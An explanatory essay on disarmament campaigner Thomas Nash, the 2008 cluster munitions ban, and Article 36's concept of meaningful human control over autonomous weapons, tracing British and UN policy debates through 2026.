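# Thomas Nash, Article 36 and the case for meaningful human control over weapons

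## Who is Thomas Nash, and what did he learn from the ban on cluster munitions?

Thomas Nash is a New Zealand disarmament campaigner who coordinated the international coalition behind the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. In 2011 he and Richard Moyes, a colleague from that campaign, founded Article 36, a London non-governmental organisation (NGO) that works on the harm weapons do to civilians. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for its proposed legal requirement that people exercise informed, deliberate and accountable control over each individual attack by weapons that find their own targets. The phrase centred the argument on the duties of people rather than the capabilities of machines, and governments have been discussing it, or wordings meant to replace it, since 2014.

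An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a further human decision. A person still chooses when to switch it on and where to send it, but not which particular vehicle or person it strikes. The category includes fairly simple machines. According to Article 36's *'Virtually no public scrutiny'* (2015), a summary of two interviews with Nash, the immediate worry is more about the next generation of drones, sent out to pick targets and fire, than about advanced artificial intelligence.

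### The law and the forum

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and may not use a weapon they cannot direct at such a target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

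These rules leave a good deal to judgement, and people disagreed about whether cluster munitions broke them. Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, wrote in *Cluster Munitions* (2006), an issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that the weapons broke both the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the rule of proportionality. In the same issue, two of the institute's researchers, John Borrie and Rosy Cave, reported that many experts did not think the weapons inherently indiscriminate. As long as both readings were possible, a government could keep its stocks and say that it obeyed the law, so the campaigners wanted a rule that named the weapon.

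The obvious place to make one was the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 2003 they agreed a protocol on the explosives that wars leave behind. Nash complained in the same UNIDIR issue that it was full of caveats, that its key technical annexes were not binding and that it did not deal specifically with cluster munitions. Talks on anti-vehicle mines had gone on for five years without producing a rule.

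Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Nash and Moyes named their organisation after this article.

### From Palmerston North to Geneva, London and back

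Nash grew up in Palmerston North, the son of academics. In 1995 he was the youngest member of a New Zealand delegation that went to France to protest nuclear testing in the Pacific, according to Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role* (2018). He took a degree in political science and French in Wellington, then got the first job he applied for, as executive assistant to Clive Pearson, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador in Geneva. The work was partly clerical. In Victoria University of Wellington's *How to get 400 organisations to campaign for disarmament* (2020), he says it taught him about budgets, project proposals and how to run a meeting, and that understanding political theory will not get a campaign going without these skills.

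In Geneva, Nash helped Pearson prepare for the 2001 UN conference on the small arms trade, according to the Aotearoa New Zealand Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster bomb campaign thanks Thomas Nash* (2011). There he also met people from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the movement behind the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. He moved to Ottawa in 2003 to work for one of its members, Mines Action Canada. The next year he became coordinator of the new Cluster Munition Coalition, and he stayed until 31 January 2011, according to the coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011). He was 31 when he left.

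He directed Article 36 until he returned to New Zealand in 2017. There he stood for Parliament as a Green, helped found a foreign policy think-tank, New Zealand Alternative, and in 2019 won a seat on the Greater Wellington Regional Council, where he chaired the climate committee. His profile at The Conversation still lists those council posts, but he did not seek re-election in October 2025, and Greater Wellington Regional Council's *2025 Election Results and Returns* (2025) does not list him as a candidate.

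### How the campaign won the ban

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from the air or fired from the ground, that opens and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. A single M26 rocket carries 644 of them. Some hit civilians during the attack, while others fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens, where they can explode if somebody touches them.

The coalition that Nash came to run began in The Hague in November 2003. It first demanded that states take responsibility for clearing all the unexploded ordnance they leave, and the CCW's protocol of that year met a weakened version of this demand. Nash observed that governments were willing to admit that unexploded ordnance was a problem while keeping their cluster munitions and defending the right to use them. By the end of 2004, the coalition had switched to a simpler message, that nobody should use cluster munitions at all.

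It based the message on evidence from the field. After the 1999 war in Kosovo, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that about 30,000 unexploded bomblets remained, and found that the people they killed or injured were 4.9 times as likely to be under 14 as the victims of anti-personnel mines. Nash himself documented the effects of Israel's cluster munitions in the war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. In the first month after the ceasefire of 14 August, the UN recorded 87 civilians killed or injured by duds and identified 519 contaminated sites. Figures like these achieved what legal argument could not, because an army that called its weapons reliable now had to explain the number that had failed.

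The NGOs disagreed about what to ask for. Human Rights Watch, which reasoned from humanitarian law, wanted a moratorium and accepted that some types might be lawful. Handicap International reasoned from the experience of its field staff, some of whom threatened to resign if it accepted anything less than a ban. Nash's article, *Stopping cluster munitions*, favours prohibition for practical reasons. Soldiers may not follow detailed restrictions in combat, and outsiders can hardly verify whether they did, whereas a breach of a ban is easy to see. Nash also wanted to reverse the usual burden of proof, so that users and manufacturers would have to justify any exception.

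Some countries acted against cluster munitions before there was an international ban. Belgium's ban entered into force on 9 June 2006, after Handicap International had put the subject before the Senate, and Norway announced a moratorium the same month. Some NGOs had already hardened their positions in February 2006. When the CCW's review conference declined to open negotiations on a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo for February 2007. Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history based on more than 90 interviews, follows the process from Oslo through Lima, Vienna and Wellington to Dublin. To participate fully in Dublin, states first had to subscribe to a declaration drawn up at Wellington, so the full participants had already accepted the purpose of the meeting. Outright opponents stayed away and had no veto.

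The coalition had 170 member organisations in 48 countries in 2006 and grew as the conferences went on. Massey University gives its later size as 300 NGOs, while Victoria University of Wellington gives 400 organisations in 100 countries. More than 110 nations agreed the treaty in Dublin on 28 May 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *111 nations agree landmark ban cluster bombs* (2008). The treaty opened for signature in Oslo that December.

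In *Interview with Thomas Nash*, which the Catalan peace institute ICIP published from a debate he held in Barcelona in November 2009, Nash pointed out that the article on help for victims came out of the Dublin negotiations stronger than it went in, though negotiation usually weakens a draft. The definition of the weapon was more of a compromise. Moyes, who led the coalition's work on it, was dealing with governments that wanted to keep certain sensor-guided munitions. The final text excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. The "ban" therefore also separated acceptable from unacceptable versions of a technology. Nash had been relaxed about this in 2006, when he cited Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter's view that one person's ban is another's regulation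 and that the question is whether the rule deals with the harm.

### Britain changes its mind

The pressure worked on Britain, though it was a reluctant state. Britain owned cluster munitions, had used them in Kosovo and Iraq, and in November 2006 still considered them lawful and militarily useful.

The campaigners began by challenging the government's reasoning. *Out of Balance*, a 2005 report by the British NGO Landmine Action, argued that ministers had produced no evidence that they were applying humanitarian law to cluster munitions, and that they quoted selectively from the data while trying to discredit NGOs' findings. Early in 2006 Landmine Action dropped its call for a moratorium and wrote to parliamentarians asking for a ban modelled on Belgium's. A two-day seminar in London followed in March, along with questions in the House of Commons and plans for action in the Lords. In November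 there was a week of public campaigning.

The British government gave up its cluster munitions in stages. In March 2007 it immediately withdrew the older "dumb" types but kept newer ones, including an artillery shell whose bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism. This shifted the dispute to reliability, where the field evidence was strongest. Norway had tested some of its own stock in late 2005 and found a failure rate twice the 1% it expected, and clearance teams in Lebanon were finding unexploded bomblets that had self-destruct mechanisms. On 28 May 2008, near the end of the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up the remaining types.

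Human Rights Watch called this "a decisive policy shift" and credited its own work countering American efforts to make allies undermine the ban, but that is an advocacy group's account of its own success. The government abandoned its distinction between good and bad types of cluster munition only after evidence had weakened it, which fits the claim that NGOs mattered. The same events would also fit an explanation that gave more weight to Parliament, other NATO members or a prime minister ready to overrule his officials. The change outlasted the conference. Nash told his Barcelona audience that Britain was by then questioning whether American bases on its soil should hold any cluster munitions.

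### The lessons Nash drew

Nash made the boldest of these arguments in a 2006 article, written before the CCW's review conference. Under the heading "Succeeding through failure", he argued that if the conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, the next best outcome was a clear breakdown. A vague mandate for more discussion would let governments look busy for years, as they had over anti-vehicle mines. A visible failure would leave the states that had admitted the problem with "little credible option" but to act by themselves. States that still did nothing would be using what he called the tyranny of the consensus rule as an excuse.

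The forecast was right, partly because Norway's government had advocated a prohibition from its first address to parliament and was willing and able to pay for another forum. Matthew Bolton and Nash credited this partnership in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (2010), an article on how medium-sized wealthy states and NGOs divide the tasks. The states speak in the negotiations, fund the work and give diplomatic cover, while the NGOs gather evidence, supply expertise, lobby and attract publicity. Bolton and Nash argue that, because neither has the military or economic power to compel anyone, such coalitions do best when they change the terms of the debate, publish credible data and make the weapon's defenders prove their case, using private persuasion as well as the press. They add that NGOs should present a united front, let the people affected by the weapon lead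 the work, and keep some independence from the governments that fund them. Nash had run the cluster munitions campaign himself, and we cannot tell from a single success which of these things it needed.

On going ahead without the major powers, Nash told his Barcelona audience that the choice is often between a good treaty with some countries missing and a weak one that everybody signs. He expected stigma to make the weapon harder to use, sell or finance, even for states outside the treaty. The record since then is mixed. New Zealand said in its *General Statement* (2026), made at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's Third Review Conference, that the convention had embedded a norm against use and so saved lives, though this is a committed member's judgement and hard to measure. But the United States decided in 2023 to supply cluster munitions to Ukraine, and Lithuania has withdrawn from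 the treaty. New Zealand deplored the withdrawal and welcomed Vanuatu's accession in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on Cluster Munitions 13th Meeting of States Parties*.

Nash also admitted at the Barcelona debate that the campaign had been obliged to treat cluster bombs as a special case, though he did not believe they were one. Other explosive weapons have the same indiscriminate effects on a smaller scale. To get a prohibition, campaigners must first persuade people that a set of weapons forms a distinct category, which depends on language as much as on facts. He was thinking of bombs and shells in towns, but his remark applies at least as well to autonomous weapons, which people had to define as a category before most of them existed.

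### The second fight, in 2011

In November 2011 opponents of the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea, pressed the CCW's review conference to adopt a protocol with a lower standard. In *We are all Costa Ricans today*, written on his way home from Geneva, Nash (2011) said the protocol would have made future use of the weapons more likely by offering governments a legal alternative to the treaty. The ICRC, UN agencies and the Cluster Munition Coalition worked with Norway, Mexico and Austria to keep the objecting states united. More than half a million people signed a petition. At what Nash calls the pivotal moment, Costa Rica rejected the draft on behalf of 50 states.

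Nash conceded that some supporters of the protocol sincerely believed it would reduce harm. He credited the outcome to a clear aim, good organisation and the determination of individual diplomats to stick together under pressure from their allies, rather than to moral conviction. He took the result as evidence about who sets the rules in world affairs, and immediately named nuclear weapons and the bombing of towns as the next problems to tackle.

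The episode complicates his complaint about consensus. Fifty states could stop the protocol because the CCW needed everyone's agreement; under majority voting they might have lost. Nash told UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, in 2014 that consensus is always good to have but that there should be an option to vote when a handful of states block or dilute a text. The great powers could have used that option too in 2011. He seems to object less to the rule itself than to its effect when reformers want something new.

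Moyes and Nash (2012) turned these experiences into a general argument in openDemocracy's *Restarting disarmament*. The UN's disarmament bodies, they wrote, are "a significant part of the problem". Consensus gives each state a veto, and the annual round of meetings uses up the officials, money and attention that more productive talks would need. Governments that want reform should meet somewhere else, agree a strong standard among themselves and worry later about who has joined. Such a standard would shape the terms on which even those who ignore it have to defend themselves. Moyes and Nash did see limits to the model. Processes like Oslo's take a great deal of funding and energy, and are very hard to start while the standing meetings continue. (Whether the model suits a weapon with no victims yet to count is a doubt that critics would press later.)

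In the same article, the authors called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", systems able to select and attack targets without a human making the decision. They admitted that this might sound like science fiction but said that civil society should organise immediately. The article appeared a year before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began its public work.

### Article 36 and the scrutiny of new weapons

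By then Nash and Moyes had their own organisation, Article 36. Nash told UNA-UK that they started it because they could find no existing body that would leave them free to take up any weapon that needed attention. Moyes had run mine clearance operations and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Nash knew the diplomats. Autonomous weapons were only one of their subjects, and for some years not the main one. In 2014 Nash was spending most of his time on an expert meeting about explosive weapons in populated areas, and a year later he still ranked the use of those weapons as the greatest concern. Article 36 also worked within the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Article 36's April 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons came out of this wider programme.

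In one of the 2015 interviews, Nash contrasted weapons with medicines and most consumer goods, which have to pass tests before they reach the public. He said there was "virtually no public scrutiny" of the development and fielding of new weapons. He suggested that anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions might never have come on to the market if states with serious humanitarian concerns had conducted proper reviews.

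That is hard to believe in full. If many experts in 2006 still thought cluster munitions lawful in principle, an honest reviewer decades earlier could well have approved them. Nash (2015) partly concedes this in *Las tecnologías de la violencia y la desigualdad global*, an essay for the human rights journal *Sur*. He says that such decisions are as much political as technical or legal, and that a government may give more weight to a weapon's supposed effectiveness than to the harm it does. His narrower claim, that few states carry out Article 36 reviews and those that do disclose little, is better founded. Britain and the United States had offered reviews as an alternative to new law on autonomous weapons. Nash replied that a proper review would itself provide good grounds for prohibiting these weapons.

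The essay's main argument is about inequality. Nash compared the world's 20 largest arms exporters with the 20 largest importers, leaving out importers that were also on the first list. Income per head was $38,700 for the exporters and $12,954 for the importers. Rich states make the weapons and poorer ones tend to suffer their effects. In parts of Pakistan, for example, children had learned to fear a clear sky because of armed drones. Nash expected autonomous weapons to widen the gap between states with military and financial power and those without. The trade figures establish the existing pattern, but not that autonomy will make it worse. Some of Nash's own data also fit the pattern less well, since many of the largest importers of small arms are rich.

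Nash had firmer evidence on which countries take part in making the rules. Article 36 collected attendance lists and statements from 13 disarmament forums and processes between 2010 and 2014, and found that the poorer a country was, the less likely it was to attend, hold office or make its own statements. In the specialised sessions of meetings on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on average only about 1% of the treaty's low-income members made a statement. The gap was smallest at the recent conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which were held outside the established forums and aimed to attract a wider range of countries. The states most exposed to a weapon were often absent when others discussed it, which was another reason, besides the veto, to distrust the established forums. Nash still urged governments to use the UN talks on autonomous weapons that had just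 begun, and to agree a ban before the opportunity passed.

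## What was wrong with British policy, and what does "meaningful human control" require?

Article 36 first made its case about autonomous weapons against the British government. It published *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy, on 23 April 2013, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. Article 36 already wanted a ban, and the paper made that ban part of a wider demand that international law oblige people to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. This obligation would apply to people using any kind of weapon, while a ban would require governments to agree first on which machines to forbid.

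### A promise and a doctrine note

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Earlier that month he had said that no planned offensive system could attack targets without involving a human in the decision.

The Ministry of Defence had written something rather different in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a doctrine note dated 30 March 2011. The note described an unmanned aircraft patrolling an area in search of a particular type of target. If the aircraft reported what it found and a person then authorised an attack, the ministry saw no legal difference from an attack by a manned aircraft. The ministry thought it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. This would be "entirely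 legal", in its view, as long as it could show that the controlling system assessed the principles of humanitarian law properly and kept to the rules of engagement.

The note put it some way off. It said that testing would be slow and expensive, and that distinction and proportionality would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which it predicted within 15 years. It said a degree of autonomous operation was probably achievable already where targets were easy to tell apart and there was little else around. The note also carried less authority than Article 36's use of it might suggest. Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, explains that such notes go through less rigorous staff work than formal doctrine and sometimes serve to start a debate.

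The problem was that the minister's promise and the ministry's note can both be true. Somebody always decides to launch a weapon and sets some limits on its mission. If that counts as human control, the patrolling aircraft is under human control too, and the promise excludes nothing. Article 36 described and rejected this loose reading in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the press release that accompanied the paper. Outsiders could not work out what ministers meant from practice either, because Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons, kept its rules of engagement confidential, and had not agreed to tell Parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon. Article 36 argued that even the reviewers could hardly do their job if nobody had defined how much human involvement a weapon needs.

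Ministers also maintained that existing law was adequate and a ban unnecessary. Article 36 replied that if the government thought these weapons unlawful, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If the government thought them lawful, Article 36 argued, there was even more reason for a new rule, since it had already promised not to use them. This argument is not conclusive, because a government can consistently believe that a weapon would be lawful under some conditions and still decline to build it, which is roughly the position Britain took two months later. A better argument for a treaty seems to be that such a policy lasts only as long as ministers want it to and binds no other country.

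### What each attack requires

In the paper, Article 36 set out three minimum requirements for meaningful human control and said there might be others. First, the people who plan and operate an attack need to know what is in the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

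None of these is much use without the others. Article 36's November 2013 briefing for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and knows nothing else. This person acts, and a court could perhaps punish him afterwards, but he has no idea what he is shooting at.

The requirements apply to individual attacks because that is the level at which the law requires commanders to exercise judgement. The rule of precautions in Additional Protocol I applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". An attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 holds that control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. In Article 36's background paper *Key elements of meaningful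 human control* (2016), Moyes later explained that if commanders only had to judge larger units, they could approve a large operation as acceptable overall even though it contained many strikes that would each break the law.

### The argument from moral agency

The ministry had treated distinction and proportionality as difficult problems for a machine to solve. Article 36 called this a "rather naïve" view of the law, because it assumes the problems have solutions. Most of the argument is in a long endnote to the April 2013 paper.

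The argument starts from the rule of proportionality. Nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage. Lawyers and governments disagree about what to count on each side and what to do when the facts are uncertain, so somebody has to make a moral judgement, and at present that is an individual human being. The law also develops through these judgements and the disputes about them. Its rules get their force from people repeatedly choosing to comply, but this choice has value only if they were free to do otherwise, and nobody is likely to want a machine that is free to commit war crimes. Handing the judgement to machines would therefore change the nature of the law, however well the machines performed.

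Better technology does not answer this argument. The ministry's 15 years ran out in March 2026, but on Article 36's view it does not matter how far artificial intelligence has advanced. The argument shows that a person must make a moral judgement, but the separate point about individual attacks is needed to determine how often. A commander who weighs the expected harm before firing a shell has made such a judgement, even if the shell then picks out the vehicle. The claim about compliance is also open to doubt, because international lawyers look for customary law mainly in the practice of states, and a state that fields only law-abiding machines has also chosen to comply.

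Article 36 acknowledged only briefly that people violate the rules and commit abuses. If machines killed fewer civilians, keeping humans in control would mean more civilian deaths. To justify that, the value of free compliance would have to outweigh the lives lost, and the paper gives no way to compare the two.

Nash put the point more simply in the press release, saying that giving a machine the power "to decide who lives or dies" crosses a fundamental moral line. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quoted the remark in full, but it is hard to reconcile with Moyes's 2016 warning against treating machines as agents at all. On his account, a weapon that fires at certain heat patterns carries out a process that a commander has anticipated. It does not apply the law or decide anything, and the commander answers for whether the attack is lawful. The danger, on this view, is that nobody decides.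 Moyes's version is more careful because it doesn't let a commander blame the machine.

### An aircraft, a ship's gun and a shell

Article 36 acknowledged that some weapons already in service chose their own targets, notably ships' anti-missile guns such as Phalanx and sensor-fuzed shells such as the German SMArt 155, but it did not call either kind acceptable. Its requirements lead to different conclusions about these weapons and the ministry's patrolling aircraft, for reasons that have little to do with how sophisticated the machines are.

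Once the crew switch on its automatic mode, the ship's gun fires at incoming missiles faster than anyone could press a button. In open sea and under attack, it meets all three requirements. The crew know where their ship is and what is going on around it, and very few civilian objects behave like a missile in flight. They took a positive action when they switched the gun on, they can switch it off, and the captain is plainly accountable. The same gun would fail the requirement of information if the crew left it running for weeks in a busy harbour, with settings loose enough to include light aircraft.

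The shell is a harder case. A gunner fires it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first match, and nobody can intervene after launch. The positive action and the person accountable for it are clear enough. Whether the commander has enough information depends on the size of the area, how recently somebody observed it, and what else fits the pattern. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might fit it. The shell probably meets the standard over open country where a scout has just seen a column of tanks, but it does not on a road that refugees are also using.

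The patrolling aircraft, as the doctrine note describes it, is not under meaningful human control. Launching it is a positive action, but may come hours before the first shot. The commander knows what type of target it will look for, but cannot know who will be standing beside the vehicle it finds. It may then go on to strike other vehicles without anyone considering them. The commander can answer for the launch, but hardly for the strike on a third vehicle, about which no one made a judgement. If the aircraft were confined to a small, observed stretch of desert for ten minutes and allowed a single shot, at tanks only, it would differ little from the shell. It would then be under meaningful human control, even with the same software.

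British forces had already faced this problem in practice. Article 36 (2014) describes Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a stored target signature. Its users can program it to ignore everything until it reaches a given point, or everything outside a set area. According to research from the Peace Research Institute Oslo that the briefing cites, these limits were not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact, and the missile was given extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final target. This supports Article 36's claim that armies already control weapons through the context of their use. It also suggests that British practice was better than the ministry's written policy.

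### From three requirements to four elements

In its briefings of November 2013 and May 2014, Article 36 turned the requirement of information into limits that designers and commanders can set. A sensor detects only a proxy for a "military objective", such as heat or shape, so the user needs to know what else shares that proxy. If the area is small and fixed and the weapon operates for a short time, a commander can reasonably be expected to know what is there. Article 36 asked governments to explain how they controlled the weapons they already owned, since otherwise their assurances about future weapons were worth little. It also predicted that control would erode as armies cited better sensors to justify letting weapons operate over wider areas for longer.

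Article 36 also made its legal demand firmer. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), which Nash delivered, it asked for a treaty containing the positive obligation.

Moyes's paper of April 2016 starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompting, without understanding why, is not in control in any real sense. So some control is necessary and it must be substantial. "Meaningful" is the label for that threshold. Moyes was fairly relaxed about the word, and said that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. He then divided human control into four elements:

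- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability, for the people who produce and maintain the system as well as the commander

The 2013 requirements did not include the technology itself. Time has also become more important. Information goes out of date, so a weapon that operates for a long time may need a way to stop it. Moyes argued that a larger area or a longer time necessarily means less control if the surroundings are equally complex. Complexity matters because a commander may understand a large expanse of sea better than a small piece of land.

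The paper's most original argument concerns the word "attack", because the law sets no maximum size for one. If a weapon strikes the individual vehicles of a group gathered in a place the commander knows well, most people would call that one attack on one objective. But if the same group is spread over a wider and wider area, at some point the commander is no longer judging anything specific. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to stretch the term until one legal judgement covered what used to need many. National weapon reviews would not prevent this, since the standard that reviewers apply would be stretching too. This is a stronger reply to the British position than anything in the 2013 paper, because it explains how civilians could lose protection even if every state reviewed its weapons honestly.

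Moyes did not say exactly where the line falls, and he admitted that his four elements do not settle it. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), Article 36 added that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. It proposed that weapon reviewers use a set of such tests to apply a new international obligation. It also described "meaningful human control" as a placeholder for limits that states had yet to work out. Critics who call the phrase vague therefore partly agree with its inventors, though they draw a different conclusion.

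### Who devised the phrase?

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control" and cites the April 2013 paper. The phrase "human control" was already in use. A group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had warned about the loss of human control, and the US Department of Defense used the phrase in a 2012 directive. Article 36 added "meaningful" and tied the control to individual attacks. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks, an omission UNIDIR thought likely to cause misunderstanding.

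The April 2013 paper names no author. Article 36's website says that Moyes promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" as "an organising term" in the debate, which doesn't establish that he invented it. In the press release of 23 April 2013, Nash called for "a watertight policy requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack", and Moyes asked for a commitment to the same thing, which he said didn't seem a lot to ask. Moyes wrote most of the later elaboration, some of it with Heather Roff of Arizona State University, his co-author on *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Since it is unknown which of the two men thought of the phrase first, it is safest to say that the organisation coined it, that Moyes did most to develop it, and that Nash, as director, argued for it in public.

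### British policy since 2013

Britain did not accept the invitation to define control. It told the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013 that existing rules were sufficient. In *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), Nash called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" because there had been no public or parliamentary debate.

Parliament held a debate on 17 June. According to Hansard (2013), the Labour MP Nia Griffith asked what level of human control the government considered sufficient, and why Britain alone had opposed a moratorium. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, repeated that weapons would always be under human control and that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous ones. He thought existing law would prevent anyone from developing them. When another MP, Paul Flynn, mentioned a naval weapon that runs by itself once someone has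 set it, Burt replied that setting the parameters was "the human element". Article 36 had called exactly this reading insufficient two months before. Burt also agreed with Griffith that robots would never meet the requirements of humanitarian law, whereas the doctrine note had allowed that they might one day. He reserved the right to develop and use the technology as it evolved, within the law.

In November 2014 the government was more forthcoming and gave details that an outsider could check. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015) quotes a statement to Parliament that Britain was "working to define" meaningful human control with interested parties. The statement also said that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every weapon release, and that a human acquired every target except with a few defensive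 systems such as Phalanx. Article 36 asked whether a weapon might still choose particular vehicles within a group after a human had authorised its release, the same problem raised by the sensor-fuzed shell.

The official definition of an autonomous weapon undid much of this progress. Article 36's *UK government* reproduces a letter of 6 January 2017 to Moyes from Paul Larkin, a Foreign Office official. Larkin accepted that defining "human control" would be part of "an essential first step" in the UN talks, which Article 36 welcomed. But he defined autonomous weapons as systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Nothing of the kind existed or was likely to for many years. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* had already criticised this definition in 2016 as futuristic,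 and Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, made a similar point to a parliamentary committee. It made the British promise very cheap. The doctrine note's patrolling aircraft understands nobody's intent, so Britain could have built it without building an "autonomous weapon". (The ministry later withdrew the note in favour of new doctrine, *JDP 0-30.2*.)

The ministry changed its approach in June 2022, when *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds and attacks its own targets. Moyes (2022) replied for the British members of the campaign in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, and UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* carries the same statement. He welcomed the removal of the old definition but wrote that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy did not mention limits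 on how long or over what area a weapon operates, or the need to understand its target profiles, and it did not single out machines that fire on people as a particular concern.

By 2024 the UK Government was telling the UN that fully autonomous weapons are those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Moyes had proposed a definition of this form in 2016, identifying unacceptable weapons by the human control they lack, but the government adopted the form without the substance. Its wording is also less specific than the statement of November 2014, since a person may be "involved" without assessing the target or authorising the shot. In a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, ministers promise meaningful and context-appropriate involvement across a system's "lifecycle", including its development. That has some merit, because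 programmers do shape what a weapon will strike. But it allows involvement at the design stage to make up for its absence in an individual attack, which Article 36's formula was meant to rule out. Moyes can now argue this point within the ministry, as a member of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel.

Since then the government has written more about acquiring autonomous systems than about controlling them. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, began his answer with plans to combine crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, according to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). *The Defence Investment Plan*, of June 2026, gives £100 million over four years to a taskforce whose projects include swarms of uncrewed systems that use artificial intelligence. In the plan, the government also gives a new Uncrewed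 Systems Centre the job of establishing "a regulatory pathway" for autonomy, and promises a policy framework on the responsible use of artificial intelligence later.

Weak sources suggest that the government may reduce the human role. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that Pollard's successor, Al Carns, suggested in 2026 that exceptional circumstances might require removing humans from targeting decisions. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a post on a company blog, describes the investment plan as allowing some future weapons to strike without a human authorising each strike. If that is accurate, Britain has given up its November 2014 assurance that a human authorises every weapon release, though it has not necessarily broken its 2022 policy, which never specified authorisation.

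Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and Wes Streeting became defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government has not changed direction, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) found in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that it had "doubled down" on military artificial intelligence. On 20 October 2026 the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran answered a question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate it. She mentioned a UN resolution, work with NATO allies and "practical risk-reduction measures", but not a treaty or human control (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

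## How did the idea enter the UN talks, and what became of it?

Article 36 called for an international ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012. In *Killer robots debate gets serious*, Article 36 describes itself as the first NGO to do so, building on the work of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars who had sought a prohibition since 2009. (The later campaign counted this committee as an NGO too, so the claim to have been first is doubtful.)

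On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to campaign together. Many of them already knew each other from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which Article 36 calls the first detailed case against autonomous weapons by a civil society organisation. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 NGOs met there to plan national and international action. Article 36, the British member, handled the British press.

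Nash had run the Cluster Munition Coalition, but he only helped to lead the new campaign, which Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated. Article 36 had one of the nine seats on the steering committee. The launch statement, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), lists Nash as one of five principal spokespeople, with British policy as his subject. He said in it that a pre-emptive ban was "both necessary and achievable", but only if people acted at once.

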